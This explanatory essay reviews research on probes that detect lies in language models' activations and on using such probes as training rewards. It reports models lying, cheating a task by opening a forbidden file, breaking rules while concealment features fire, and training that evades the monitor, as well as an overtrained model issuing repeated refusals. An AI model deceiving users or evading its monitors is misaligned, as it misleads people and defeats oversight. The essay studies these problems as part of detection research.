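If personas can differ in their beliefs, a lie detector needs a rule about whose beliefs count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check this belief by asking each question five times. Under their definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it says that the moon landing was staged, even though the character believes it. They chose this definition because a false claim can harm users whatever the reason for it.

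The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including an astrologer, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a medieval physician. Each model answered about 1,500 questions once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. A probe could succeed on this data by detecting the character's prompt, so the researchers made a second version that places both answers after the same character's prompt.

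They added three tests in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a game reward false answers, so the next false answer is more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for "7 + 6" in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

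They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table gives AUROC scores for some of these on Llama.

| Probe's training data | Answers under their own prompts | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
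| Did-You-Lie questions | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the earlier probes scored far below 0.5 on the compliance test, so they usually ranked the correct answer in the wrong brackets as the more dishonest one. The exception scored 0.96 on that test but ranked every pair in the persona-belief test in the wrong order.

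The new probe's training data include true and false statements, their negations, and questions the model is told to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers label "Yes" as honest, although it breaks the instruction. They designed this training with likelihood and compliance in mind, so the probe's perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The character questions are a fairer test, and the probe averaged at least 0.90 on them in all three models. Its lowest score was 0.69, for the wizard in Gemma 3 27B.

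Compliance and likelihood don't explain every failure. In Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three added tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, which means it usually marked the factual answer as the lie. It may have been tracking what the character would believe, but then it should also have failed in the case of Nora.

### Falsity, belief, intent and role

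A detector that flags a lie may be responding to the statement's falsity, its contradiction of the model's belief, an intent to deceive, or the model's playing a role. The capital of Australia again gives cases in which some of these are present without the others. "Belief" here means default belief.

| Situation | Model's statement | False? | Contradicts belief? | Intent to deceive? | Playing a role? |
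|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Sydney | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ordinary lie | Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie by a model that believes "Sydney" | Canberra | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line for an ignorant character in a story | Sydney | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accurate answer while playing a tour guide | Canberra | No | No | No | Yes |

The trivia lies in Cooney and colleagues' first test are false, contradict the model's belief and usually follow an instruction to deceive, so a detector could pass by tracking any of these. The data from von Klinski and colleagues can show whether a detector tracks belief or obedience, but not whether it tracks belief or falsity, because the team discarded every question on which the model's default belief was wrong. Their new probe may therefore track either what is true, as far as the model can tell, or what the assistant believes. To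 distinguish these, researchers would need questions on which the model is confidently mistaken.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that instruction-pair probes detect intent. The training sentences stop before the fact is complete, as in "The blue whale is the", and the same words appear under both instructions, so the probe can't learn falsity from them. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts.

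The small effect of the facts is weaker evidence for intent than it seems, because each fact appears equally often with both labels and so can't help predict the label. The default instructions also ask the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, which mixes intent with role-playing. The default probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A probe trained with instructions about outright lying marked the same answer as honest. The default probe may have been responding to the model's departure from its role, much as other probes penalised correct answers in the wrong brackets.

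Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. Across ten test sets, the default probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single probe reached 0.72. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set gave 0.80, but that figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results. When they generated new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception concerns them and build a probe for it.

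### Internal evidence in a developer's safety report

Anthropic has used internal signals of this kind to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a commercial model. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of public notes on the model's 2026 system card, describes sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4a*, features for concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. *Section 4b* reports that Anthropic also ran an automated search for deception-related features in samples of the model's training transcripts.

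These features detect something closer to intent than to falsehood, since a model can avoid suspicion without saying anything untrue. They may also activate when a model is only writing about manipulation, as the default instruction-pair probe did on fiction. To use them as lie detectors, researchers would need to test them on statements where the model's belief is known, including honest mistakes and true statements made while playing a role.

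## Using an internal truth signal as a training reward

Developers who have a probe for false claims can make its score part of a model's reward, which takes far less work than checking every claim. A high score may usually indicate that a claim is true, but the danger is that training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the model more truthful. This is an example of a general problem known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

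### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose a model gives one of two replies to a question, each half the time. A probe on the model's activations scores the honest reply at 0.8 and the misleading one at 0.3, so the average reward is 0.55. If training makes the model give the honest reply 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.75. But the average also rises to 0.75 if training changes the activations so that the misleading reply scores 0.7, and in that case the model still gives users the misleading reply half the time.

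Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects mathematically. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the reply $y$, and let $r_\theta(y)$ be the reply's score. In simplified form, training moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\right]$$

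The first term makes high-scoring replies more probable. The second changes the activations so that the same reply scores higher. If the probe reads a copy of the model with frozen weights, each reply has a fixed score and the second term is zero. Researchers can also let the probe read the model being trained but leave out the second term. A reply's score can then drift as the weights change, but training doesn't directly raise it.

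### Rewarding corrections and retractions

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google. They asked Gemma questions that call for long, detailed answers in fields such as law and medicine. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer, looked them up on the web and labelled 23% of them unsupported. Another 2026 paper, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, also turns internal signals into a training reward.

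The researchers used Gemini's labels to train four probes, each a small attention network rather than a linear probe. The first finds where each claim begins and ends. The hallucination probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. The correction probe estimates whether a revision replaces a false claim with a true one, and the retraction probe estimates whether a revision withdraws the right claim.

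When the hallucination probe gives a claim a probability of at least 0.7, the model gets the claim back in a separate prompt and has to keep, correct or retract it. In one answer, the model had written that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission blocked the deal in 2019. In its revision, the model said it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and advised checking the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction.

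The reward is roughly the product of three terms: whether the revision is legible, whether it is specific, and its score from the correction or retraction probe. The starting version of Gemma judges the first two. A vague revision receives 0 and an illegible one receives −0.2. Otherwise, a correction receives its probe score $s$ and a retraction receives $0.65(s-\lambda)$, with limits on very high and very low scores. Retractions receive less because withdrawing a claim is easier than repairing it, so the model might otherwise retract everything. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the revisions. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a correction with a probe score of 0.8 receives 0.8, and a retraction with the same score receives 0.455.

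During training, all four probes read a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes text written by the model being trained. The model being trained can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. A wrong correction may still score highly if it resembles a right one.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table divides this reduction into three parts, using averages calculated from their results.

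| | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| With revisions placed in the answer as the model writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the errors that revisions resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10% is a change in what the model writes without help. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it didn't achieve this by saying less. The 35% arises because once an answer contains revisions, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the revisions act as examples of caution. The revisions did harm in about 3% of answers, for example when the model wrongly said it had never heard of the legal case it was discussing and then kept retracting what it wrote.

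The last 13% is a net figure. Revisions resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer but spoil about 0.9 true ones that the hallucination probe had flagged by mistake. The trained model almost never kept these true claims, whereas the starting model kept about 37% of them. The reward explains this change because it credits only corrections and retractions. Training probably didn't destroy much ability to tell true claims from false ones, because the starting model had also kept 39% of the false claims in the training data. In the finished system, the hallucination probe selects which claims to revise, and the model produces the revisions.

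Some of the improvement does not require reinforcement learning. With the same probes and with revisions placed in its answers, the starting model made 31% fewer errors. A version fine-tuned on the reward probes' training data made 39.4% fewer in a single run. The 58% figure comes from using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 revisions, but a single revision gives about 57%.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the reward probes with grades that Gemma gave when prompted. For each flagged claim, they sampled 256 revisions from the starting model and chose one using either the probes or Gemma's grades. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for Gemma's grades and 17% for a single revision. They conclude that Gemma's activations contain information about the quality of revisions that its grades don't reflect. But the probes were trained on more than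 600,000 labelled revisions and Gemma's grading wasn't, so some of the advantage may come from the labels.

### Did the probes stay valid?

The best evidence that a higher reward meant better revisions comes from Gemini's grades. With one revision per claim, the share of flagged false claims that the model resolved rose from 17% to 52%. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data using nearly the same prompts. If it tends to accept a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes would learn to reward that mistake and the grades would not reveal it. The researchers reduced this risk by checking more than 500 examples by hand.

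The researchers also tested the probes on the trained model's own activations. The hallucination probe caught 61% of false claims, compared with 62% in the starting model. This is a weak test of Goodhart's law because training never rewarded the model for changing that probe's score. The reward probes are a better test. When the researchers used them to choose among 32 revisions, the chosen revision resolved about 55% of the flagged errors, whether the probes ran on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's.

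The reward probes therefore still work on the trained model's activations. But both tests use the same text, so their agreement can't rule out revisions that mislead the probes in both models. Prasad and colleagues think that learning to revise was easier for the model than learning to evade the probes, but acknowledge that more training might change this.

### Frozen and trained readouts

Fel and colleagues, who, like Prasad's team, work at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared frozen and trained readouts on two tasks that don't involve truth. In one, a Qwen model had to use arithmetic to reach a target number but could cheat by opening a forbidden file. In the other, two chat models answered harmful requests. The researchers penalised signs of cheating or harmfulness in the activations, then tested the original probes on the trained models.

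| Source of the score during training | Cheating probe, balanced accuracy | Harmfulness probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Frozen model | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Model in training, second term left out | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Model in training, second term included | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |

Leaving out the second term accounted for most of the difference, and freezing the model added little. For the cheating task, the frozen model was a larger Qwen model rather than a copy. Even where the original probe failed, a new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 for cheating and 0.84–0.86 for harmfulness, so most of the information remained. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, and a truth probe might behave differently.

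A valid probe also doesn't guarantee good answers. When Fel and colleagues continued training for much longer with a frozen reader, the model began to write long moralising passages or repeated refusals. These outputs scored well because they were harmless, but they were of little use.

### When training with a lie detector produced honest models

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) set a harder test than Prasad and colleagues, whose reward didn't deliberately favour false claims. In this test, an undetected lie receives a higher reward than the truth. Each of the 65,000 examples contains some information given to an assistant, a question about it, and two possible replies. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful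 reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

They trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples, using the original model's activations, and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated rater values the truth at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. If $R$ is the value of the lie, the rater prefers the truthful reply with probability

$$P(\text{truth preferred})=\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^R}$$

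An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives a detected lie a 12% chance of beating the truth, although Cundy and Gleave report about 5%.

If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, a lie is worth $2(1-d)-d$, or $2-3d$, on average, which is less than the truth is worth whenever $d$ is above one third. But this calculation assumes the detection rate stays constant during training, and the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed that honesty could require a much better detector.

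Detector accuracy mattered most when the training method let the model explore. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from their rewards. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90%.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped. GRPO maximises

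$$J=R-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $R$ is now the reward for a reply, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a change that earns 1 more in reward is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10 to the divergence. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, increasing $\beta$ brought the deception rate towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. It presumably helped because the starting model was mostly honest, so a strong penalty could equally preserve the habits of a dishonest model.

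A less accurate detector was enough to keep deception low when the model explored less. DPO trains on fixed pairs of replies, so the model generates none of its own during training. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the DPO model's replies were deceptive, and the rate stayed below 25% across the realistic range of detectors.

Under other conditions, training produced models that were dishonest and mostly undetected, even though the detector read only the original model's activations. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the original model therefore doesn't guarantee honesty. Prasad and colleagues also let their model explore, so their better result may be due in large part to a reward function that didn't give extra reward for false statements.

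Cundy and Gleave's experiments use one data set and count a reply as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the prompt. Their detector also had an easier task than the probes Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie. Most of those probes would fall well short of a 90% detection rate. A strong penalty may also be impractical, since developers of reasoning models tend to use increasingly weak penalties.

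### What the rewarded signal is for

Training can give a new function to the truth signal in the model being trained, but not to the corresponding signal in a frozen copy, which training doesn't change. If the trained model's signal helps Gemma decide what is wrong with a claim both before and after training, its causal role stays the same. But pre-training maintained the signal because it helped predict text, whereas the new training maintains it, if at all, because it helps Gemma write revisions that the reward probes score highly.

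On the modern-history account, the signal's function could now be to help produce either true revisions or high-scoring ones. These descriptions usually pick out the same revisions, just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" usually pick out the same objects for the frog. But when a false correction scores highly, the reward still favours it. If training also changes the activations directly to raise the score, it may preserve a signal because of its effect on the probe, even if the model no longer uses that signal to choose its words.

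The new training may also do nothing to maintain the signal. Researchers could test this by removing the signal during reinforcement learning. If reward fell on revisions that need factual judgement, but not on those that need only clear writing, that would be evidence that the training was maintaining the signal because it helps the model get facts right.
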